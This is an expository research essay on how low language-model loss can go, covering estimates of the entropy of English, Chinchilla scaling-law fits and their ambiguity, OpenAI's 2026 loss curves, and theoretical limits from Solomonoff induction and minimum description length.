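| Measurement | Predictor | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
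| Shannon | human guesses, 100 characters of context | Jefferson biography | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King | 12 people betting | Jefferson biography | 1.25 to 1.34 |
| Brown and colleagues | program using the two previous words | documents from 1961 | 1.75 |
| Takahira and colleagues | compression program, extrapolated | several English collections | 1.13 or 1.30 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Reddit stories | about 0.92 |
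| Greene | Qwen3-14B | news from 2026 | 0.60 |

### Why English has no single entropy

The estimates in the last column differ partly because the texts and writing systems differ. In Greene's tests, the same model needed 0.56 bits per byte for the encyclical and 1.87 for *Finnegans Wake*, a novel James Joyce wrote largely in invented words. Zhong and colleagues found lower entropy in children's stories than in adult fiction, and higher entropy in modern poetry. Takahira and colleagues' estimate for Chinese is higher, at 3.85 bits per character, mainly because a Chinese character conveys more information than a letter.

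Strictly, an entropy rate is defined only for a source with fixed probabilities, such as the laughing program. English comes from millions of people who write about different things for different reasons, and no one knows the true probabilities. We can average over a collection of text, but the result would change if the collection had more poems or legal contracts.

It is also unclear how much the ideal predictor should know. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that says Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo. The last word surprises most readers, but not those who know the fact. Some of the apparent randomness in text is therefore ignorance, which a model can reduce by training on more text. We would have to specify what text a predictor has already seen before we could say what the lowest possible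 loss is. The definition also gives the predictor unlimited computation, which no real model has.

An estimate of the entropy of English is unreliable if the model was trained on the test text. Brown and colleagues point out that a model could assign the test sample a probability of one, for a loss of zero. Even restricting the vocabulary to words that occur in the sample would lower the estimate unfairly. Keeping the test text out of training was easy in 1992, but today's models train on much of the internet and can memorize some passages after seeing them only a few times. A low loss on the Declaration of Independence, for instance, would be weak evidence about the entropy of English.

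### Hilberg's conjecture

Estimates also fall when the predictor has more of the preceding text. Shannon's results seemed to level off at around 100 characters. In 1990, the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued that they instead fitted a pattern in which the total information in a text grows with the square root of its length. A text 100 times as long would then contain ten times as much information. The entropy per character would keep falling as the text went on, and the entropy rate would be zero.

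Takahira and colleagues rejected this because their curves showed no sign of approaching zero, but their program's 32-character limit makes it a poor test of what distant text contributes. Scheibner and colleagues used four language models that could use thousands of characters of preceding text. At 100 characters, the losses on web pages were within Shannon's bounds. These losses were still falling at about 10,000 characters, though much more slowly than Hilberg's square root implies, but the losses on poetry seemed to level off.

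Part of the improvement came from tokens that became almost certain once the model had seen enough of the document. Long-range patterns also took longer to learn. When the researchers trained their own model, its loss with short contexts soon settled near its final value, while its loss with long contexts fell much more slowly.

A weaker version of the conjecture, due to Łukasz Dębowski, does not require the entropy rate to be zero. Suppose that the information in *n* characters is

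H(*n*) = *hn* + *An*^β

where *h* is the entropy rate and β is between 0 and 1. The information that two neighbouring blocks of *n* characters share is 2H(*n*) − H(2*n*), which works out as *A*(2 − 2^β)*n*^β. The *hn* terms cancel, so researchers can test whether shared information keeps growing without knowing *h*.

Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, ran this test on 500 historical books and 500 scientific documents. They had four language models predict a block of text with and without the block before it, and used the difference in surprise to estimate the information the two blocks share. They measured text in bytes because the models had different tokenizers. They estimated β at 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents. At β = 0.6, blocks ten times as long share about four times as much information.

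In a related test, the loss on short passages fell with each of twelve doublings of the context, without levelling off. When the researchers shuffled chunks of the context but left the nearest chunk in place, the context reduced the loss by less.

Each doubling of context reduces loss by less than the one before. For the largest Llama model on books, the reduction shrinks by about 22% each time. If that continued forever, all future doublings together would reduce loss by only about 3.5 times as much as the latest one did. Loss could therefore keep falling as context grows without ever going below some positive level, so these results do not show whether the entropy rate is zero.

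Memorization may also exaggerate the trend, because the models could have been trained on some of the historical books, and a longer excerpt would make those books easier to recognize. Still, the results give little support to the idea that English stops becoming more predictable after a page or two. A model that makes better use of long documents can reach a lower loss on the same text.

### People and models at the same game

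The players in Cover and King's experiment needed about 1.3 bits per character, while recent models need 0.6 to 0.9, but they were tested on different texts. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on the same kind of web text. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses at the next token and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't seem to help much.

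These scores are much lower than the 80% in Shannon's experiment because a token often contains a whole word, which is harder to guess than a letter. People may have been at a disadvantage because they were unfamiliar with tokens, and the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were complete words. Similarly, in a separate study of a podcast transcript, the combined guesses of 50 people scored 28% and GPT-2 scored 36%.

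Human loss is harder to measure, because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues showed people two candidates, the true token and one from a small GPT-2 model, and asked how likely each was to be correct. From 1,640 comparisons, they estimated that people had a higher loss than the model. Their estimate of the difference is unreliable because participants could choose only 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring confusing. People are also generally poor at expressing confidence as a number.

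An earlier claim put people ahead of GPT-3, with a perplexity of 12 against 20.5. A perplexity of 12 is the uncertainty of choosing among 12 equally likely words. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human sentences sounded and did not predict any words. Its researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of weak language models and extended it far beyond the data.

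Oh and Linzen attribute the models' advantage largely to memory. Models retain many more facts and phrases from training than a person could, and they have exact access to every earlier word in the text. When a passage repeats, a model gives the repeated words a probability close to one, while people predict them less accurately. Models that were better at predicting text used to be better at predicting which words slow readers down. Since about 2022, the most accurate models have been worse at this because they give too many words a high probability.

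A model can have a lower loss than people and still write worse. GPT-2 predicted tokens better than people did, but its writing was much less coherent. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to judge the probability of every continuation someone else might have chosen.

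## The irreducible loss in scaling laws

Scaling laws offer another way to estimate how low loss can go. Researchers train many models of different sizes, fit a curve to their losses, and calculate the level at which the curve would flatten out, called the irreducible loss. In the best-known scaling law, it is about 1.7 nats per token according to the original fit and 1.8 according to a later one. This difference is more than half the gap between a 70-billion-parameter model's loss and the irreducible loss in the original fit.

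### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

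Here *L* is the loss in nats per token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to the limited text. These two terms make up the reducible loss and shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with infinitely many parameters and unlimited text. The formula is called the Chinchilla scaling law, after a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained according to its findings.

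Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The refit raised *E* by 0.12, about four times its standard error of 0.03. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors has explained that the fitting program averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them, and the smaller numbers caused it to stop before it had found the best fit. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that justifying the paper's narrow confidence intervals would have taken about 600,000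 training runs.

Within the range of the experiments, the two sets of constants give similar losses:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.11 | 2.13 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.79 | 1.88 |
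| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The predictions of the original formula and the refit differ more as models grow. For a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.79, which no amount of compute could reach under the refit.

### Why the floor is hard to locate from above

A curve with a low floor and a slow decline can look almost the same as one with a higher floor and a faster decline, until the loss gets close to the floor. Suppose a company trains three models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and measures losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.30. The first step lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.30, or three-quarters as much. If each further step lowers the loss by three-quarters as much as the one before, all those steps together will lower it by another 0.90, so the floor is 1.40.

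Suppose the last measurement was slightly off. If the true loss was 2.28, each step lowers the loss by four-fifths as much as the one before, and the floor is 1.00. If it was 2.32, the floor is 1.67. An error of up to 0.02 in either direction, less than 1% of the loss, could put the floor anywhere between 1.00 and 1.67. Measurements nearer the floor would narrow this range. With losses of 1.50, 1.44 and 1.42, the same error in the last measurement would put the floor between 1.32 and 1.44.

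Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found the same problem in real data. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each of four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in how much compute a model would need to reach a given loss.

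Improving the fitting software would help, because the usual method missed the best possible fit in all four sets, but it would not remove the problem. In an artificial dataset, two fits both within 1% of the best possible still implied amounts of compute that differed 75-fold.

Other results from scaling laws are more dependable. The refit gives an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this ratio holds under various changes to the analysis. Researchers can check the ratio by training models with more or less text per parameter, but they can't check *E* in the same way because they can't train a model whose loss is below it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, reports that the choice of formula,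 training set-up and fitting method can all change a paper's conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check them.

Even a perfectly measured *E* would be the lowest loss that one recipe can approach, and the text might allow a lower one. For example, Kim and colleagues' ensembles reached a lower loss than the minimum in the formula they had fitted to single models. *E* could likewise be higher than the entropy rate if the models in the experiments, whatever their size, could not use some pattern in the text. At four characters per token, the two values of *E* are about 0.61 and 0.66 bits per character. Recent models already do about that well on news articles, although these are different texts.

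### The loss curves of 2026

AI companies rarely publish their models' losses, but OpenAI did so in November 2026. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI measured the losses of 13 models after pretraining, on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models have gone below 0.8. These losses can be lower than the Chinchilla floor because code is more predictable than ordinary text.

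Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The second rate is about seven times the first, but this ratio depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives a range of four to ten. It also reports that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. Kaplan published the Anthropic curve in response to Pachocki. The two companies tested their models on different text, so it makes sense to compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels.

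One explanation for the acceleration is that researchers found better algorithms and data, perhaps with the help of AI. This would fit the fairly small training runs that Kaplan disclosed. Pachocki thinks many further advances in pretraining are conceivable in quick succession as soon as 2027. But OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

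A second explanation is that OpenAI had built up a backlog of improvements. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research paying off at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then scaled up several times in quick succession with compute it already had. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

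The acceleration could also be an artefact of the measurements. As Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes, OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer put 5% more characters of code into each token, a model that predicted as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That increase is more than half the size of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and it would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was. It would not explain the steep fall in loss since then, unless the tokenizer changed again. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of code was small.

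The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different doubt, that a test on code would exaggerate recent models' progress because they train on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, provides some evidence against this. He measured the losses of 19 models with downloadable weights on web text, code and other material written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated. But he did not test OpenAI's models, and the mix of training data may have changed more at OpenAI than elsewhere.

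The backlog best explains the timing. It accounts for the long flat stretch in OpenAI's curve (GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older) and for the weaker acceleration at Anthropic. It is also compatible with real efficiency gains, since much of the backlog was research. If the backlog is the main cause, the recent rate of 0.156 a year will not last, and the average since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, is a better guide to the future.

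### How much reducible loss remains

Whichever explanation is right, OpenAI's curve does not show how far the loss is from the floor, because a curve that bends downwards does not indicate where it will level off. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects models to reach losses of 0.68 to 0.70, so he presumably thinks the floor for this code is even lower.

The table compares two values for the irreducible loss that are both compatible with the published figures. It converts loss into effective compute using the exponents from the refitted Chinchilla formula. When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and text, reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.18, so halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much compute.

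| | If the floor is 0.65 | If the floor is 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss of GPT-3.5 (0.99) | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Reducible loss of GPT-4 (0.91) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Reducible loss at 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Share of GPT-3.5's reducible loss that remains | 32% | 64% |
| Increase in effective compute from 0.91 to 0.76 | about 120-fold | about 6-fold |
| Further increase needed to reach 0.70 | about 80-fold | about 2.4-fold |

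Models have shed two-thirds of the reducible loss if the higher floor is right, but only about a third if the lower one is. Reducing the loss by another 0.06 would take a great deal of effective compute in the first case and little in the second. The fall in loss since GPT-4 likewise represents either 2 OOMs of effective compute or less than 1, depending on the floor. The exact compute factors are only illustrative, since the exponents come from ordinary text and the methods of 2022, and code probably has different ones. With the original fit's exponents, each halving of the reducible loss would take almost twice as much compute.

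### Small reductions in loss and large gains in ability

Even if developers eventually came very close to *E*, small reductions in loss could still bring noticeable improvements. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy, so a large gain on the few hard ones may barely change it. The closing bracket in a line of code counts as much as the one number in a proof that is hard to work out.

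Suppose one token in every 1,000 is a difficult step in an argument. A model gives the right token a probability of 10% at these steps, and a better model gives it 90%. The loss at each difficult step falls from 2.30 nats to 0.11, which lowers the average loss by only 0.0022 nats. OpenAI's models improved by that much about every five weeks even during the slow years. But the first model would get ten difficult steps in a row right once in 10 billion attempts, and the better model would do so about once in three.

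Real models show some jumps of this kind. Du (2024) reports that performance on certain tasks stayed at the level of random guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all these tasks. Performance depended on the loss, regardless of whether a model had reached it through more parameters or more data. OpenAI's figures suggest a similar jump at a higher level of ability. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki links the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The (geometric) average probability given to the correct token rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for this model, which seems a small increase for such a large difference in mathematical ability.

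Nobody knew in advance what a model with a loss of 0.76 would be able to do, as Yudkowsky remarked when the chart came out. Pachocki's expectation of further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a guess, since researchers have so far understood how abilities relate to loss only after the fact. Loss can also fall with very little gain in ability, as when a model learns a company's naming and formatting habits and predicts its code better without becoming a better programmer.

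### Equal loss and unequal ability

Models can also become more capable without a fall in pretraining loss. Kaplan's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that the two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but that GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176, so nearly half of the rise from GPT-4o to Astra happened while pretraining loss stayed roughly the same.

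Reinforcement learning can do this partly because it teaches a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Pretraining loss scores the model's immediate guess at each token. If a text gives 7,316 as the answer to a long calculation, a model that could find the number with a page of working still has a high loss on it, because it must predict the number without writing out the working first. METR researchers suggested in December 2026 that models differ in how well they use these extra reasoning tokens, and that this could be why broad measures of capability did not accelerate along with OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll, they presented this as a hypothesis in a note that had received less review than METR's reports.

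Ivanov estimated how much progress happens at a constant loss. The 19 models he studied came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its release date and its loss before reinforcement learning. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best models with downloadable weights improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) would therefore have happened even if loss had stopped falling.

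It is uncertain how far this applies to the leading closed models. If reinforcement learning were the only way left to improve, the gains might also shrink, because some of its success may depend on better pretrained models, but developers would put more effort into it. Ivanov also gives an extreme example of how loosely loss and capability can be connected. A model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

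*E* also doesn't limit how little compute a model needs to reach a given loss. That depends on the other four constants, which describe how quickly the loss approaches *E*. If a new training method halved both *A* and *B* without changing *E*, then by the refitted formula a developer would need only about a fiftieth of the compute to reach any loss above *E*. Better data can have a similar effect, but it is harder to see in a loss curve, because a model's loss on a fixed text depends partly on how closely its training data resemble that text. Patel and Han therefore had to compare their models by their scores on ten sets of questions.

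## Ideal learners: Solomonoff induction, description length and Bayes

The entropy rate is the average loss of a predictor that already has a perfect model of the source of its text. A learner starts without that model, so its loss is higher until it has learned what the source is like. For any source that a 125-megabyte program can simulate, a learner with unlimited computation could in theory keep this extra loss to an average of at most 0.0001 bits per token over 10 trillion tokens. Nobody can build that learner, and it is hard to say how far the result limits the learners people can build.

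### Bayes' rule with three coins

Suppose a box contains three kinds of coin. Half of the coins are fair, a quarter land heads 75% of the time, and a quarter always land heads. You draw a coin, toss it twice and get two heads. By Bayes' rule, the probability that you drew each kind is its share of the box multiplied by its chance of producing two heads, rescaled so that the three probabilities add up to 100%.

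| Kind of coin | Share of the box | Chance of two heads | Share × chance | Probability after two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1/2 | 1/4 | 8/64 | 24% |
| 75% heads | 1/4 | 9/16 | 9/64 | 27% |
| Always heads | 1/4 | 1 | 16/64 | 48% |

To predict the next toss, you average the three predictions using the last column as weights, which gives an 81% chance of heads. A predictor that works this way is a Bayesian mixture. The probability it gives to a whole sequence *x* is

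ξ(*x*) = Σ *w_i* μ_i(*x*)

where *w_i* is the prior weight of hypothesis *i* and μ_i(*x*) is the probability of the sequence if that hypothesis is true. For two heads, this is 33/64.

If the coin comes from this box, the mixture gives every sequence its true probability, so nobody who sees only the tosses can have a lower expected loss. The mixture therefore sets an upper limit on how well anyone can predict, but only on average over coins drawn from the box. Someone who always assumes the coin is fair will predict better than the mixture when the coin is fair, which is half the time, but worse on average over all draws.

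The mixture also has a guarantee for every single sequence, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves in one line. The sum ξ(*x*) includes the term *w_i* μ_i(*x*), and none of the other terms is negative, so ξ(*x*) is at least *w_i* μ_i(*x*). Taking logarithms gives

−log2 ξ(*x*) ≤ −log2 μ_i(*x*) + log2(1/*w_i*)

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of someone who knew the right hypothesis from the start. Not knowing which coin it is therefore adds at most 1 bit to the total loss if the coin is fair and at most 2 bits if it always lands heads, however many times you toss it. With a million equally likely hypotheses, not knowing the right one adds at most 20 bits.

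### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

This guarantee is useful only if the right hypothesis is on the list and its weight is not too small. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved "no-free-lunch" theorems, which show that no choice of weights works well everywhere. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who tries to predict each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the days before. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting them. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Every rule is therefore right half the time on average across the eight histories, including a rule that always predicts the opposite of what happened before.

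Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, where the average counts every possible history equally. Counting them equally treats each new observation as the toss of a fair coin, which nobody can learn to predict. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert's theorems do establish that a learner can succeed only by favouring some histories over others, so a claim about the best possible learning efficiency has to specify what kinds of data source it covers.

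The histories of a world without patterns would also be almost impossible to compress. Fewer than 2^(*n*−10) files are more than 10 bits shorter than *n* bits, so fewer than one in a thousand *n*-bit sequences can be compressed by more than 10 bits. Text, pictures and sound usually compress well, so a learner that favours compressible sequences has a good chance of success in the real world.

### Solomonoff's prior

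In 1964, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every source a computer can simulate. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it an endless series of coin tosses as its program. Solomonoff's prior for a sequence *x* is the probability that the computer's output begins with *x*. A particular program of *l* bits comes up with probability 2^(−*l*), so

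M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−*l*(*p*))

where the sum runs over the programs *p* that print *x* first, and *l*(*p*) is the length of each program. If a program of 100 bits prints zeros forever, a row of a billion zeros has a prior probability of at least 2^(−100). A billion digits from real coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than themselves, so their probability is close to 2^(−1,000,000,000). Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol by working out how likely each continuation is under M, given the symbols so far.

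The Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) of a source μ is the length of the shortest program that turns coin tosses into samples from μ. Solomonoff's guarantee follows from the same argument as the one for coins. With probability 2^(−K(μ)), the tosses happen to begin with that shortest program. The computer then uses the remaining tosses to generate a sample from μ, which begins with *x* with probability μ(*x*). Therefore M(*x*) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(*x*), and

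−log2 M(*x*) ≤ −log2 μ(*x*) + K(μ)

Over a text of any length, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor is at most K(μ) bits higher than that of a predictor that uses the true source distribution. If the source's complexity, K(μ), is 10^9 bits (125 megabytes), the extra loss over 10^13 tokens averages at most 10^9/10^13, or 0.0001 bits per token. That is less than a twenty-thousandth of the irreducible loss, which is about 2.6 bits per token by the refitted Chinchilla formula.

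Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, describe what this means for a source with no randomness, such as a program that generates a film. If the shortest version of the program is *N* bits long, Solomonoff's predictor makes fewer than about *N* mistakes and then predicts the rest of the film perfectly. It makes a mistake only when programs with at least half the remaining weight predict the wrong symbol, so each mistake removes at least half the weight. The true program keeps its weight of 2^(−*N*), and after *N* halvings the other programs would have almost no weight left.

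Nobody knows the complexity of the source of human text. It could be far more than 10^9 bits, since people write about an enormous number of names, places and events. At 10^12 bits, the guarantee would allow up to 0.1 bits of extra loss per token, which is larger than some of developers' hard-won gains.

### Minimum description length

Solomonoff's predictor sums over every program that fits the data. A more practical approach is to choose the single hypothesis that minimizes the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to encode the data with its help. Jorma Rissanen, an information theorist, named this the minimum description length principle in 1978.

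For example, suppose a coin lands heads 6,000 times in 10,000 tosses. Listing the results one by one takes 10,000 bits. If you first state that heads come up 60% of the time, which takes about 7 bits, you can encode the tosses in about 9,710 more, saving about 280 bits overall. But if heads had come up 5,030 times, stating a bias of 50.3% would take 7 bits and shorten the encoding of the tosses by only a quarter of a bit, so under this principle you would treat the coin as fair. Counting the length of the hypothesis in this way protects against overfitting.

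Neural networks do badly by this standard when there is little text to compress. The smallest of Greene's models has 600 million parameters, which take up 600 megabytes at one byte each. Sending the model with a megabyte of news that it has compressed takes about 600 times as much space as the uncompressed news. zstd, an ordinary compression program, reduces the same news to 31% of its size. Greene estimates that the model becomes worth sending only once there are about 2.88 gigabytes of text.

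Prequential coding avoids sending the parameters. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the network's predictions, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their copies on that batch in the same way, so the copies stay identical. They repeat this for each batch. The length of the message is the sum of the losses at every training step, which is the area under the loss curve, plus the length of the training program.

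According to *Rethinking Description Length*, Blier and Ollivier found in 2018 that codes based on successive prediction were much shorter than codes that transmit a trained network. Successive prediction also makes any training run comparable with Solomonoff's predictor, provided that each piece of text is scored when the network first sees it. A learner that reaches a low loss slowly has a larger area under its loss curve than one that reaches it quickly, and the extra area measures the code length added by slower learning.

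### The cost of learning a billion parameters

Rissanen also found how large this cost has to be for a learner that knows the right formula but not the values of its parameters. With *n* observations, nobody can estimate a parameter much more precisely than to within 1/√*n*. Picking out one of about √*n* distinguishable values takes log2 √*n* bits, which equals half of log2 *n*. For *k* parameters, the total is therefore about

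(*k*/2) log2 *n*

For one coin and 10,000 tosses, this gives 6.6 bits, the number needed to state the bias in the example above. In 1984, Rissanen proved that as *n* grows, no predictor can do noticeably better than this except for a negligible share of the possible parameter values. His result is an upper bound on learning efficiency, whereas Solomonoff's is a lower bound on how well a particular learner will do.

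For 10^9 parameters and 10^13 tokens, the formula gives 2.2 × 10^10 bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. This is about 20 times the figure for a source of 10^9 bits, because each parameter takes about 22 bits to specify at the precision that 10^13 tokens allow.

We can compare this with real language models using the data term in the Chinchilla formula, which is the part of the loss that comes from having limited text. In the refit, this excess loss is about 0.05 bits per token for a model trained on 10^13 tokens. The 0.05 is the excess at the end of training, while 0.002 is an average over the whole text, so the table gives both.

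| | Average extra loss over 10^13 tokens (bits per token) | Extra loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's predictor, source of 10^9 bits | at most 0.0001 | no separate guarantee |
| Rissanen's formula, 10^9 parameters | 0.002 | 0.00007 |
| Chinchilla data term, refit | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The fitted term is about 40 times Rissanen's figure on average and about 700 times at the end. A learner that achieved Rissanen's rate would reduce its extra loss to 0.05 bits after about 14 billion tokens. This looks like room to improve sample efficiency by nearly 3 orders of magnitude.

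But Rissanen's formula assumes that some setting of the parameters describes the source exactly. No network with a billion parameters describes human text exactly, and larger networks keep learning more. Text contains a few very common patterns, such as the rules of grammar, and a huge number of rare ones, such as facts about a particular village. A learner improves steadily as the text covers rarer patterns, so its loss falls much more slowly than Rissanen's formula predicts.

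Even an ideal learner cannot know a fact before seeing it. If one token in 5,000 reveals a new fact that takes 20 bits to specify, these facts add 0.004 bits per token to every learner's loss, which is twice Rissanen's figure. Nobody has measured how much of the fitted 0.05 bits comes from facts that no learner could have known and how much from poor learning, so the factor of 700 is not an estimate of how much learners could improve.

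### How a learner can beat Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's argument applies to any predictor that a computer can run, whether or not it is the true source of the text. If the predictor's program is *L* bits long, Solomonoff's predictor will have a total loss at most *L* bits higher on any text. A real learner can therefore beat Solomonoff's predictor by at most the length of its own program.

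This limit is very tight for a language model that starts from random numbers. Its program consists of the training code and a seed for generating the random numbers. If these take up a megabyte, the learner can beat Solomonoff's predictor by at most 8 million bits in total, or less than a millionth of a bit per token over 10^13 tokens. Better training methods will not remove this limit as long as the program stays short and the learner does not choose the text it predicts.

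A learner with a lot of built-in knowledge can beat Solomonoff's predictor by a wider margin. A program that contains a French dictionary, for example, will predict French novels better from the first page than one that doesn't, and it may stay ahead of Solomonoff's predictor until the predictor has read enough to catch up. The dictionary would be useless on Chinese novels. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes this more precise for a variant of Solomonoff's predictor. How far this variant can fall behind a rival depends on how much information the rival has about the data, so a rival can win only on data that its prior happens to suit.

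Solomonoff's predictor therefore sets almost no limit on how efficiently a child could learn language. The functional part of the human genome holds about 63 megabytes, or 5 × 10^8 bits. The 100 million words that a child hears contain about the same amount of information, at five characters per word and one bit per character. The theorem therefore allows a newborn to have built-in knowledge worth as much as everything it will hear in its first 13 years. No genome really contains that much about a particular language, but the theorem can't rule out a very large head start on so little data. The limit is meaningful for a short program that reads trillions of tokens.

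The theorem also takes the data as given, so it does not limit a learner who chooses which questions to ask. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that Solomonoff induction, which learns only from passive observation, cannot represent interventions either.

### The choice of machine

The length of the program needed for a task depends on the computer that runs it. A task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. But any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so the Kolmogorov complexities they assign to a source differ by at most the length of the translator. This is the invariance theorem, and many researchers take it to show that the choice of machine hardly matters.

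Sterkenburg disagrees. The length of the translator is fixed for two given machines, but for any text we can choose the machines afterwards and make the difference in its complexity as large as we like. For example, someone could design a universal computer that prints *Moby-Dick* whenever its program starts with a 1. On that machine the novel has a complexity of about one bit, and Solomonoff's predictor would assign it a probability of about one half before seeing any of the text. The theory gives no reason to call this machine less natural than any other.

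He also criticizes the popular idea that Solomonoff induction is a "gold standard" that machine learning should approximate. For any learning method, we can find a universal machine that makes the method count as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, so the advice to approximate it doesn't rule out any method. To make the advice useful, we would have to justify choosing a particular machine, which would mean justifying a particular set of assumptions about the world. He thinks researchers would do better to study directly which assumptions their methods make and where those assumptions hold.

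This criticism matters much less for large training sets than for small ones. If two ordinary programming languages differ by a translator of 10 million bits, the choice between them changes the average loss over 10^13 tokens by at most a millionth of a bit per token. Only a contrived machine with most of the training text built in would change the result. But 10 million bits is far more than the information in a typical puzzle or a short course of lessons, so the choice of machine can completely determine what a learner predicts from a few examples.

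### Why no program can do it

To calculate M(*x*) exactly, we would have to know which programs eventually print *x*. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything and others never do, and no general method can tell them apart. Solomonoff's predictor is therefore uncomputable. We can approach its predictions by running more programs for longer, but Sterkenburg explains that we can never be sure a later approximation is more accurate than an earlier one.

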